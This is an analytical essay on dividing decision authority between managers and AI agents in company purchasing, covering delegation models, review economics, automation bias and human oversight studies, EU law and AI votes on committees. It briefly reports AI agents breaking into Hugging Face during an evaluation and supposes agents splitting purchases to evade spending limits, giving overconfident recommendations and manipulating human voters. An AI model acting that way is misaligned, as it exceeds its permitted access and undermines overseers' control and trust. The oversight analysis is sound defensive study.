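If the manager keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite whenever she knows what the suppliers are worth. Otherwise she accepts the buyer's proposal, because α*B* is better than no contract. The buyer then has real authority. Before the cost of effort, they can expect:

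Manager: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Buyer: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b

If she gives the decision to the buyer, he picks his favourite whenever he can, and otherwise follows her suggestion:

Manager: e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

Buyer: e × b + (1 − e) × E × βb

If nobody changed how hard they worked, the manager would gain *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B* by keeping control. Control matters only when both of them know the suppliers, because if only one does, that one gets their way whoever has control.

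But the buyer works harder when he makes the decision. While the manager has control, his research benefits him only if she knows nothing, so raising *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If he decides, it is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is more. Suppose that *B* is 100, α is 0.8, β is 0.6, *b* is 1, the buyer's effort cost is *e*²/2 and the manager knows the suppliers half the time. The buyer then knows the suppliers 50 per cent of the time under her control and 70 per cent when he decides. The company earns 70 if she keeps control and 71 if she delegates. If α were 0.7, it would earn 67.5 with control and 64 with delegation, because the buyer's favourites would suit the company less well. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a superior should keep the decisions she already knows well from experience, where a subordinate's initiative adds little.

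A manager can lose control of decisions even when she has to approve every one. If an agent proposes 100 contracts and she has time to investigate only 20, she will sign most of the other 80 on trust. This is sensible as long as the proposed contracts are better on average than no contract, but her signature then gives the company little control over those 80. The company could do better by letting the agent decide on the 80 least important contracts alone, so that she spends her time on the 20 that matter most.

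### An agent without a wage or a career

Several of these assumptions fail when the buyer is an AI agent. The private benefit *b* stands for perks, new skills, the chance to prove one's ability, and the trouble of carrying out the project. An AI agent has no career or free time, earns no wage, and can't resign. Aghion and Tirole point out that a company can give employees control over personal matters, such as how they dress, instead of paying them more. The company doesn't need to attract or keep an AI agent this way.

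The company also pays for the agent's research, so it can set *e* directly by allowing more computing. Suppose an agent in the buyer's place knows the suppliers 70 per cent of the time, whoever decides. With α at 0.8, the company earns 78 if the manager keeps control and 71 if the agent decides. Delegation encouraged the human buyer to show initiative, but the agent doesn't need that encouragement. An agent might still search less thoroughly when its instructions mention that a manager can overrule it, but a company can test this by giving it the same cases with and without that instruction.

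The agent's aims can still differ from the company's. An agent that has to cut costs may choose a cheap supplier when the company would prefer a reliable one, so α can be well below 1. Aghion and Tirole also assume that an uninformed subordinate admits that he is uninformed, because a blind choice could be disastrous for him too. An AI agent loses nothing from a bad contract and may confidently recommend one without having the necessary facts, so the manager can't take a recommendation as proof that the agent is informed.

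The best remaining reason to delegate to an agent is to save the manager's time and avoid delay. The organisation has to weigh that benefit against the agent's mistakes.

### Why a better AI can make people work less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a company with a human employee and an AI. The AI takes over the manager's job of finding the company's preferred option, and succeeds with probability *E* without effort. The employee still has to work to find out what the options are worth, and succeeds with probability *e*. The company chooses whether the employee or the AI makes the final decision.

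Extra effort is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to the employee if the AI decides, and (1 − β*E*)*b* if the employee decides. Both fall as *E* rises, because the employee's research changes the result less often when the AI is more reliable. The table uses the earlier values, with *B* at 100, α at 0.8 and β at 0.6. "Employee knows" is the share of cases in which the employee knows what the options are worth.

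| AI finds the best option | Employee knows, if employee decides | Company earns | Employee knows, if AI decides | Company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 25% of the time | 85% | 72 | 75% | 70 |
| 50% | 70% | 71 | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 55% | 78 | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 46% | 85 | 10% | 91 |

In this example, the employee should make the decision when the AI's reliability is below 60 per cent, and the AI should make it when reliability is higher. But the company would be better off without an AI until reliability reaches 75 per cent. The example exaggerates this loss from having an AI, because it assumes that an employee without one always knows the options. The loss disappears if employees' effort hardly responds to the AI, or if their aims differ so much from the company's that their effort is worth little.

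Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available. If the employee makes the decision, the company may even prefer an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, since the employee will then work harder to avoid depending on them. These conclusions assume that the company has no other way to motivate people, because the model leaves out bonuses, job design and patterns of communication. A real company could reward managers for finding errors, or have them record their own view before they see the agent's, and it should try such measures before buying a worse agent.

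*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) confirms in an online fact-checking experiment that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

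The contract committee could divide its work in the same way if an agent's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Confidence was not a good guide in the debates between agents that Pitre and colleagues studied, so the company should use past contracts to check whether the agent is right more often when it is more confident.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose that an agent makes an error in a share *p* of its decisions, that each error costs *L*, and that a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors before they take effect. Without a review, the company can expect to lose *p* × *L* per decision. With one, it loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* and also pays *c*, the cost of the review and the delay. A review is therefore worthwhile if

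p × d × L > c

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, the company stops one error for every 100 reviews. At $30 each, those reviews cost $3,000, so they are worthwhile only if an average error costs more than that. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the other numbers.

| Case | Error rate | Errors caught | Cost per review | Break-even cost of an error |
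|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 50% | $30 | $3,000 |
| Delay costs another $20 | 2% | 50% | $50 | $5,000 |
| Reviewer catches few errors | 2% | 10% | $30 | $15,000 |
| Renewals with known suppliers | 0.5% | 50% | $30 | $12,000 |
| New suppliers | 8% | 50% | $30 | $750 |

If 80 per cent of contracts are renewals and the rest are with new suppliers, the average error rate across the last two rows is also 2 per cent. A company that used this average would review too many renewals and too few contracts with new suppliers. The third row matters because reviewers may catch far fewer errors than a company assumes (see the next section).

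*L* is what the company loses through an error, which can differ greatly from the value of the contract. A mistake in a $50,000 order for standard steel might cost $1,000, because the company can resell the steel. A mistake in choosing $500 software could expose every customer's data. Spending limits are easy to enforce, but they are a poor substitute for an estimate of the possible loss.

Reviewers also overturn good decisions. If the reviewer in the starting example wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the good contracts, at a cost of $1,000 each, the break-even point rises from $3,000 to almost $4,000. If she blocks more than about 1.02 per cent, she creates more errors than she removes, although a wrongly blocked contract may cost less than a bad one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) describes a model by Zhong whose result depends on the same comparison between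 the errors a decision-maker corrects and those it introduces. In that model the AI should usually decide last, whereas in common practice a person approves the agent's decision.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the cost of an error as fixed, but the cost depends on whether the company can undo the decision. Suppose that a bad contract costs $20,000 if it runs its full term but only $500 if the company cancels it within a month. If the company cancels 95 per cent of the bad contracts in time, the average error costs $1,475, below the break-even point of $3,000, so the agent can sign without prior approval. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior reverses a decision only if the loss from leaving it in place exceeds the cost of reversing it. The saving depends on somebody noticing bad contracts within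 the month, so the calculation should also include the cost of monitoring.

The average cost of an error can also be low when the worst error would ruin the company. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average is $1,999, so under the rule the company would not review these decisions. A company that signs 1,000 contracts a year with an error rate of 2 per cent would suffer the large loss once in 50 years on average. Its records would probably contain no sign of the danger, yet one such loss could bankrupt a small firm. The company should therefore review any decision whose worst plausible result it could not afford, even if the average loss is small.

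The rule also applies to each decision separately, but an agent can repeat one mistake very quickly. If the agent misreads a new tax law, it could sign 100 bad contracts in an hour. Each error might cost $2,000, too little to justify a review, but together they would cost $200,000. A daily limit on how much the agent can commit would contain such losses.

Where a goal is unclear, the company can't apply the rule, because nobody has defined what counts as an error. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, contrast a clear goal, finding the cheapest vendor, with a less clear one, improving workers' health. They propose dividing authority according to whether a decision is routine, how serious its consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. In one of their cases, an AI inspects the paint on car parts and decides alone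 which parts to reject. It has thousands of past examples and only two options, and a mistake would do little harm. If a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides, but a person checks its decisions. When a company is choosing the site of a new factory, the AI screens locations and challenges people's reasoning but does not make the final choice. These cases illustrate the framework, but the paper does not test whether companies that follow it make better decisions.

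MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, and recommends automating those that are low in both. At One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand, an agent turns marketers' requests into database queries that select groups of customers, which has cut the time needed by 60 per cent. The review rule can handle clear but risky decisions, since they have a high *L*. Ambiguous decisions need a person to settle the goal first. If the company wants a "responsible" supplier, for example, a manager has to decide whether low emissions can make up for poor working conditions before an agent can choose the supplier.

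### Authority that grows with a track record

When an agent is new, nobody knows its error rate on the company's contracts. If it makes 100 decisions without a mistake, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3 per cent. It would take about 150 decisions without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 2 per cent.

Bayesian methods start with a cautious estimate and update it as evidence arrives. For example, the company could begin as if the agent had already made one error in 20 decisions. Its estimate would then be

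(1 + errors found) / (20 + decisions checked)

If a review costs $30 and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the review rule gives the following limits on what the agent can decide alone.

| Agent's record | Estimated error rate | Review if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 5% | $1,200 |
| 80 decisions, no errors | 1% | $6,000 |
| 81 decisions, one error | 2% | $3,030 |
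| 280 decisions, no errors | 0.33% | $18,000 |

The agent gains authority slowly, and its first error after 80 good decisions cuts the limit by half. To keep the estimate accurate, the company must check a random sample of the decisions the agent takes alone, because it would otherwise find no errors among them. Checking one in 20 would cost an average of $1.50 per contract. Checks should include what happened after signing, because the text of some bad contracts looks sound. As with voting weights, the company needs a separate record for each type of contract, and it should return to a lower limit when the model changes.

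Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, takes the idea further by adjusting how much weight each AI recommendation gets. The organisation combines it with a recommendation from an established process that it has checked independently:

Action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × established recommendation

If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 boxes, the usual forecast recommends 600, and the weight *w* on the AI's recommendation is 0.25, the company orders 700. In each period, the policy updates its estimate of current conditions and resets *w* based on the AI's past accuracy, the possible harm from relying on an uncertain estimate, and how the choice may affect later periods. The policy also records the AI's stated confidence, but does not treat it as proof of reliability.

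Dixon used simulations to compare this adaptive policy with five simpler ones, based respectively on a fixed weight, a confidence threshold, the AI's reliability alone, a pull towards the established recommendation, and rules modelled on American bank regulators' guidance. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but the pull towards the established recommendation did best when the AI was persistently poor.

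The comparison favours the adaptive policy because Dixon scored all six on the objective that this policy is designed to maximise. In a replay of historical market data, its investment performance was only competitive with the alternatives. The weighted average also suits quantities better than approvals. A company can't sign 25 per cent of a contract, but the contract committee could use the average to adjust the agent's spending limit.

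### Authority and access

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority, the decisions it has permission to take, from its autonomy, how independently it acts in practice. An agent with permission to choose any packaging supplier might still ask a manager every time. In their simulation of a beer supply chain, greater autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. It helped the companies nearer the brewery and harmed those nearer the customer, so a company can't assume that acting more independently makes an agent better or worse.

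An agent's access, as distinct from its authority, means which systems it can reach and what it can do in them. If an agent has authority to sign contracts up to $3,000 but uses a manager's password for the payment system, it may be able to pay out $50,000. An instruction not to do so would limit its authority but not its access. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July.

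The company should therefore set the $3,000 limit in the payment system and give the agent its own account. The company also needs a limit per supplier, because an agent could split a $9,000 purchase into three $3,000 contracts, possibly without intending to avoid the rule. When the agent loses some of its authority after an error, somebody has to lower the limit in the payment system the same day.

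### When private advice shifts authority

An agent with no decision rights can still change who controls a decision. In a 2025 working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, last revised in August 2026, Ferreira and Li model a chief executive who can consult an AI in private instead of asking the board. She looks for deals and assesses them. Asking the board for help improves her decisions, but it also suggests that she lacks ability and makes her dismissal more likely. Shareholders therefore want a board somewhat friendly to her, so that she will admit when she needs help.

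In the basic model, the chief executive judges half of the deals correctly on her own. An AI that could judge 70 per cent of all deals correctly would get only 49 per cent of the ones she can't judge, because those are harder than average. With its help, she would need the board for about 26 per cent of deals instead of 50. To keep her talking to the board, shareholders make the board even friendlier to her, even if it then sometimes keeps her when a better replacement is available. Because her job is safer, they can also pay her less. The lower pay offsets her greater job security, so she is no better or worse off, but the company loses value because it keeps weaker executives for longer.

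The board also becomes friendlier and pay falls if the AI only improves the chief executive's own skills, although the company then benefits from her better work. Giving the directors an AI as well offsets part of the effect on monitoring. The AI would reverse this effect only if it improved the directors' skills much more than the chief executive's.

These results are theoretical, and Ferreira and Li do not test them on real boards. But the contract committee could face the same problem on a smaller scale. A manager who doubts a liability clause might once have asked the other members, who could have examined it. If she settles the matter privately with an agent, they may never hear of the doubt, and their votes give them less real authority than before. The company could ask managers to attach the agent's advice to the contract file, but they will probably comply only if admitting a doubt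 doesn't count against them.

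## Does a human with the final word catch the AI's mistakes?

Many companies let an agent recommend and a manager decide, assuming that she will stop its mistakes. To do this, she needs enough time to look at each case and the skill to tell a good contract from a bad one. She also needs information that the agent lacks, such as what a supplier's last customer told her on the phone, because two readers of the same file tend to miss the same things. Finally, she must be free to reject the agent's recommendation, which she isn't if her director treats every rejection as a delay.

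*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control matters because a manager with plenty of time and skill may still sign without reading.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It causes errors of commission, such as when a manager signs a bad contract because the agent recommended it, and errors of omission, such as when she overlooks an expired insurance certificate because the agent didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject sound automated advice.

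An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the suggested rating was always right for the first ten images. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice also made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without advice.

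*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine paid online workers to make predictions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts can show automation bias too, as the radiologists did, but results from online workers probably overstate how often a manager would follow bad advice about her own suppliers.

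People can also be too sceptical. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. The researchers compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets made better use of the algorithm than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but the comparison can't prove it because cadets differ from other people in many ways.

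When advice arrives may also affect how much people rely on it. People in the target task committed to an answer before they received advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion first. Committing first may protect people from bad advice but also make them more likely to reject good advice. Having managers record their own view first therefore suits a company that worries more about signing bad contracts than about missing good ones.

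Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If a manager can approve a contract with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the company is encouraging her to approve. Earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of that bias among pathologists.

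### Can people catch an agent's mistakes?

Most of these experiments tested advice on a single question, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anybody sees the result, which often looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, or had a fault that the checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running general checks that could not have revealed the fault.

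More information about an agent's work does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

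The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which used to ask the user's permission for each action by default. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to work with it in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

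An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. The testers added so little because the classifier also blocked nearly all the commands they refused.

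Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the permission requests with the classifier, and they may be too unfavourable to people. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a dangerous command. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each side would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the result shows how little protection human approval can give. In the previous section's starting example, a manager who caught only 13.6 per cent of errors would raise the break-even cost of an error from $3,000 to about $11,000.

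People contribute more when they have knowledge that the software lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who found which errors when one person and several agents ran three X-ray experiments. The person found 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. The true shares may be lower, because the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. But the agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. On the contract committee, a manager who recomputes the agent's totals will probably find little, but she may find more by asking whether a firm with six employees could deliver 10,000 parts a month.

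### How people supervise agents in practice

Outside experiments, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, although some of these rejections may only be requests for changes. A developer knows what she wants to build, so she can judge a plan more easily than the side effects of a single command. This suggests that the contract committee could ask managers to approve the agent's purchasing plan for the quarter instead of every order under it.

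Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that reading, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

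Interrupting an agent works only if somebody is watching it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing the finished output does not reliably reveal the agents' errors. This supervision takes more of a person's time than a final check, and companies run out of that time when agents produce more.

### What happens to review when output doubles

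*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before the company merges it into the product. By April 2026 active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

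Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by moving review to software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
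| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These results might seem to suggest that the lost human reviews had not been catching many mistakes.

The flat rates make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the value of review. A merge rate measures what reviewers let through, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have stopped checking it. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it, so the revert rate misses slow damage such as code that nobody understands any more. Reverts per developer also rose 1.4 times, and their share fell only because the number of pull requests rose faster. AI review expanded while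 human review shrank, so the software may have caught faults that people no longer caught. To separate these explanations, the company would have to choose at random which changes a person reviews and then compare the faults that appear over the following year.

AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People still examined some changes carefully, but a growing share got no human review.

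### Which cases should people review?

Suppose a large company's agents make 4,000 purchasing decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 133 hours a day, so the company would need 17 people working eight hours each without a break. If one of them were off sick, 160 decisions would wait until the next day. At ten minutes each, which is still quick for a contract, the company would need 84 people. One person could review a random sample of 5 per cent, or 200 decisions, in under seven hours at two minutes each.

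Full review may also wear reviewers out. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands once they had reviewed 50 requests, and a person who spends two minutes on each decision gets through 50 in 100 minutes. The decline may be smaller for approving contracts, which is a different task, but the last decision of the day may still get less attention than the first.

The company can also let the agent refer doubtful cases to a person, or let every decision take effect and review it afterwards. In the table, the agent makes 4,000 decisions a day and gets 2 per cent of them, or 80, wrong. The 5 per cent of cases that it refers contain half of its errors. If the company reviews decisions afterwards instead, it can still undo four out of five of the errors it finds.

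| Form of review | Reviewers | Decisions that wait | Errors stopped or undone if reviewers catch 50% | If they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, before it takes effect | 17 | All | 40 | 11 |
| Random 5%, before they take effect | 1 | 5% | 2 | 0.5 |
| The 5% that the agent refers | 1 | 5% | 20 | 5 |
| Every case, afterwards | 17 | None | 32 | 9 |

One attentive reviewer who reads only the referred cases stops 20 errors, almost twice as many as 17 inattentive reviewers who read everything. This result depends on the agent referring the cases it is most likely to get wrong. If its referrals were unrelated to its errors, the referred cases would contain only four errors, like the random sample. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some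 extent, though it may still stop to ask at the wrong moments.

Referral also changes how people judge the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians whose AI withheld its prediction when it was unsure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has. The equivalent for a purchasing manager would be missing a fault in a contract that arrived without a recommendation, so the company should test for this before relying on referral.

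Checking a random sample stops few errors directly, but it reveals errors that the agent makes confidently and would never refer to a reviewer. Suppose an agent starts to misread a tax clause and gets 40 more contracts wrong each day. If the reviewer catches half of the errors she reads, a 5 per cent sample has a 64 per cent chance of exposing the problem on the first day and 87 per cent within two days. The company can then stop the agent and recheck its recent contracts. One reviewer for referred cases and another for a sample of the rest would cost less than an eighth as much as a full review.

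Review after the fact avoids delay, but it saves labour only if the company reviews just some of the cases. Some faults have also become visible by then. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants noticed faults when a check failed, and a manager will likewise notice a bad supplier more easily once a delivery is late. However, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that people may regain control only after the agent has completed an action with serious consequences. Later review therefore suits orders that the company can cancel, but is a poor choice for payments that it can't recover.

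### Does requiring a human make AI safer?

Before companies used AI agents widely, Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when it fails. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

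One reply is that human oversight can succeed if the conditions are better, which is why *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* examines when it is effective. The West Point cadets and the experts who resisted automation bias partly support this. But Green's demand for evidence still applies, since somebody has to show that the conditions hold in a particular office. The testers who approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands had the power to refuse them, and under a written policy their approvals would have counted as human oversight.

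### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For most systems the Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so it may be enough for people to check a sample of decisions and any the system refers to them, as long as somebody can step in. An ordinary supplier contract would usually fall outside these rules.

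Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for the problem unevenly between the providers who build a system and the organisations that use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

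These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article protects individuals, so it might help a self-employed electrician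 whom an agent rejects, but not a limited company.

Under official guidance that Green quotes, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if somebody with the authority and competence to change the result is meaningfully involved, so a signature alone is not enough. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company whose manager approves nearly everything an agent recommends should therefore be able to show that she examines the cases.

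It is difficult to prove that human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that auditors can check documentation or security against fixed standards, but have no comparable method for checking oversight. A company could copy Anthropic's test by slipping contracts with known faults into its managers' queues and blocking anyone from carrying them out. If the managers caught 50 out of 100, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they catch between about 40 and 60 per cent of such faults.

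## Can a decision made with an AI's vote be legitimate?

A supplier that loses a contract may ask who decided, how they reached the decision and whether it was a good one. Each question corresponds to a kind of legitimacy in political theory. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who takes part, from output legitimacy, which depends on results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open and whether those deciding give reasons. The table applies all three to the contract committee.

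| Rule | Who takes part | How the committee decides | How good the results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager decides after hearing the others | One person who can answer for the decision; others only advise | The supplier can ask her for her reasons | Depends on her judgement and her use of advice |
| Majority vote | Five equal members, three of which are software | Every vote counts, but the majority's reasons may contradict one another | Good if the members' mistakes are independent |
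| Unanimity | Nobody on the committee can be overruled; people outside it have no veto | Members must answer every objection or lose the contract | Few bad contracts, many missed good ones |

An AI agent's vote adds little to participation, because the agent has no stake in the contract and represents nobody unless it speaks for a department. It could improve or weaken the process, because it can attach written reasons to every vote, which busy managers rarely do, but those reasons may not be what produced the vote. The case for giving the agent a vote therefore still depends on better results.

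On the day of the decision, though, nobody knows its results. A rejected supplier can judge the decision only by the procedure or by the committee's incomplete record on earlier contracts.

Good results can make up for weak participation more easily when less is at stake. Few people care who chose the printer paper if it is cheap and arrives on time. But if a contract would outsource the work of 40 employees, those employees have a claim to be heard, and a more accurate forecast does not satisfy it. Whichever decision rule the company uses, it could hold a hearing before the vote or give the employees a representative on the committee.

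### Should an AI agent have a vote at all?

The main reasons for not counting agents' votes are that agents have no stake in a contract, can't pay damages and would not be hurt by dismissal, and that whoever controls the software can change how they vote.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, exclude the agent from decisions about its own use. In their proposal, people who benefit from an AI agent pay into a fund for running it, and people whom it harms pay into a fund for stopping it. The strength of each side depends on its members' contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on:

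(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who pay 4 each have a strength of 100, while one objector who pays 36 has a strength of 36. The supporters win although they paid 20 in total, because the formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to the amount they pay. If their lead is large enough, the agent receives computing time, up to a safety limit that no contribution can raise. The agent has no money to contribute and no other way to take part.

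This argument is strongest when the agent has an obvious conflict of interest. An agent on the contract committee would have one if the contract were for the computers it runs on, but little or no conflict if the contract were for steel. Even if the agent is excluded from voting, it may manipulate the people who vote, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the central open problem. For example, an agent that writes the committee's briefing papers can sway both managers.

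The best-known advocate of an AI vote is Nurlan Zhakupov, who headed Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, when it put an AI system on its board. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), he called the appointment a "quantum leap" towards people and technology deciding together. The Russian news agency TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (January 2026) that the fund also wanted accurate, independent analysis and less influence from the human factor. An AI system has no friends on the board or career to protect, so it might reject a project that the directors support out of loyalty to one another.

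Accuracy and independence are also reasons to ask an agent for advice, so anyone arguing for a vote has to show what it adds beyond advice. Suppose two managers and one agent are each right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently. If the managers decide alone and toss a coin when they disagree, they are right 70 per cent of the time. With the agent as a third voter, the group is right 78.4 per cent of the time. But the managers would do just as well without giving the agent a vote if they agreed to follow its advice whenever they were split, which would happen in 42 per cent of cases.

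The two arrangements produce the same decisions but differ in who is accountable for them. If the agent only advises, a manager has to adopt its view and put her name to it, whereas if it votes, the contract can pass without her. A vote therefore adds most, and control of the agent matters most, when the managers might ignore good advice, perhaps because they belong to a faction that wants the contract.

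### Do people accept decisions by AI?

Researchers studying acceptance need to measure separately whether a supplier finds the committee's procedure fair, whether it trusts the committee to judge its next offer properly, and whether it complies, which here means accepting the result without an appeal. A supplier with no other customers may comply with a decision it considers unfair, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that suppliers approve of the procedure.

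Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. Each player in this game gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which kind of partner they had. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told they were playing with a bot.

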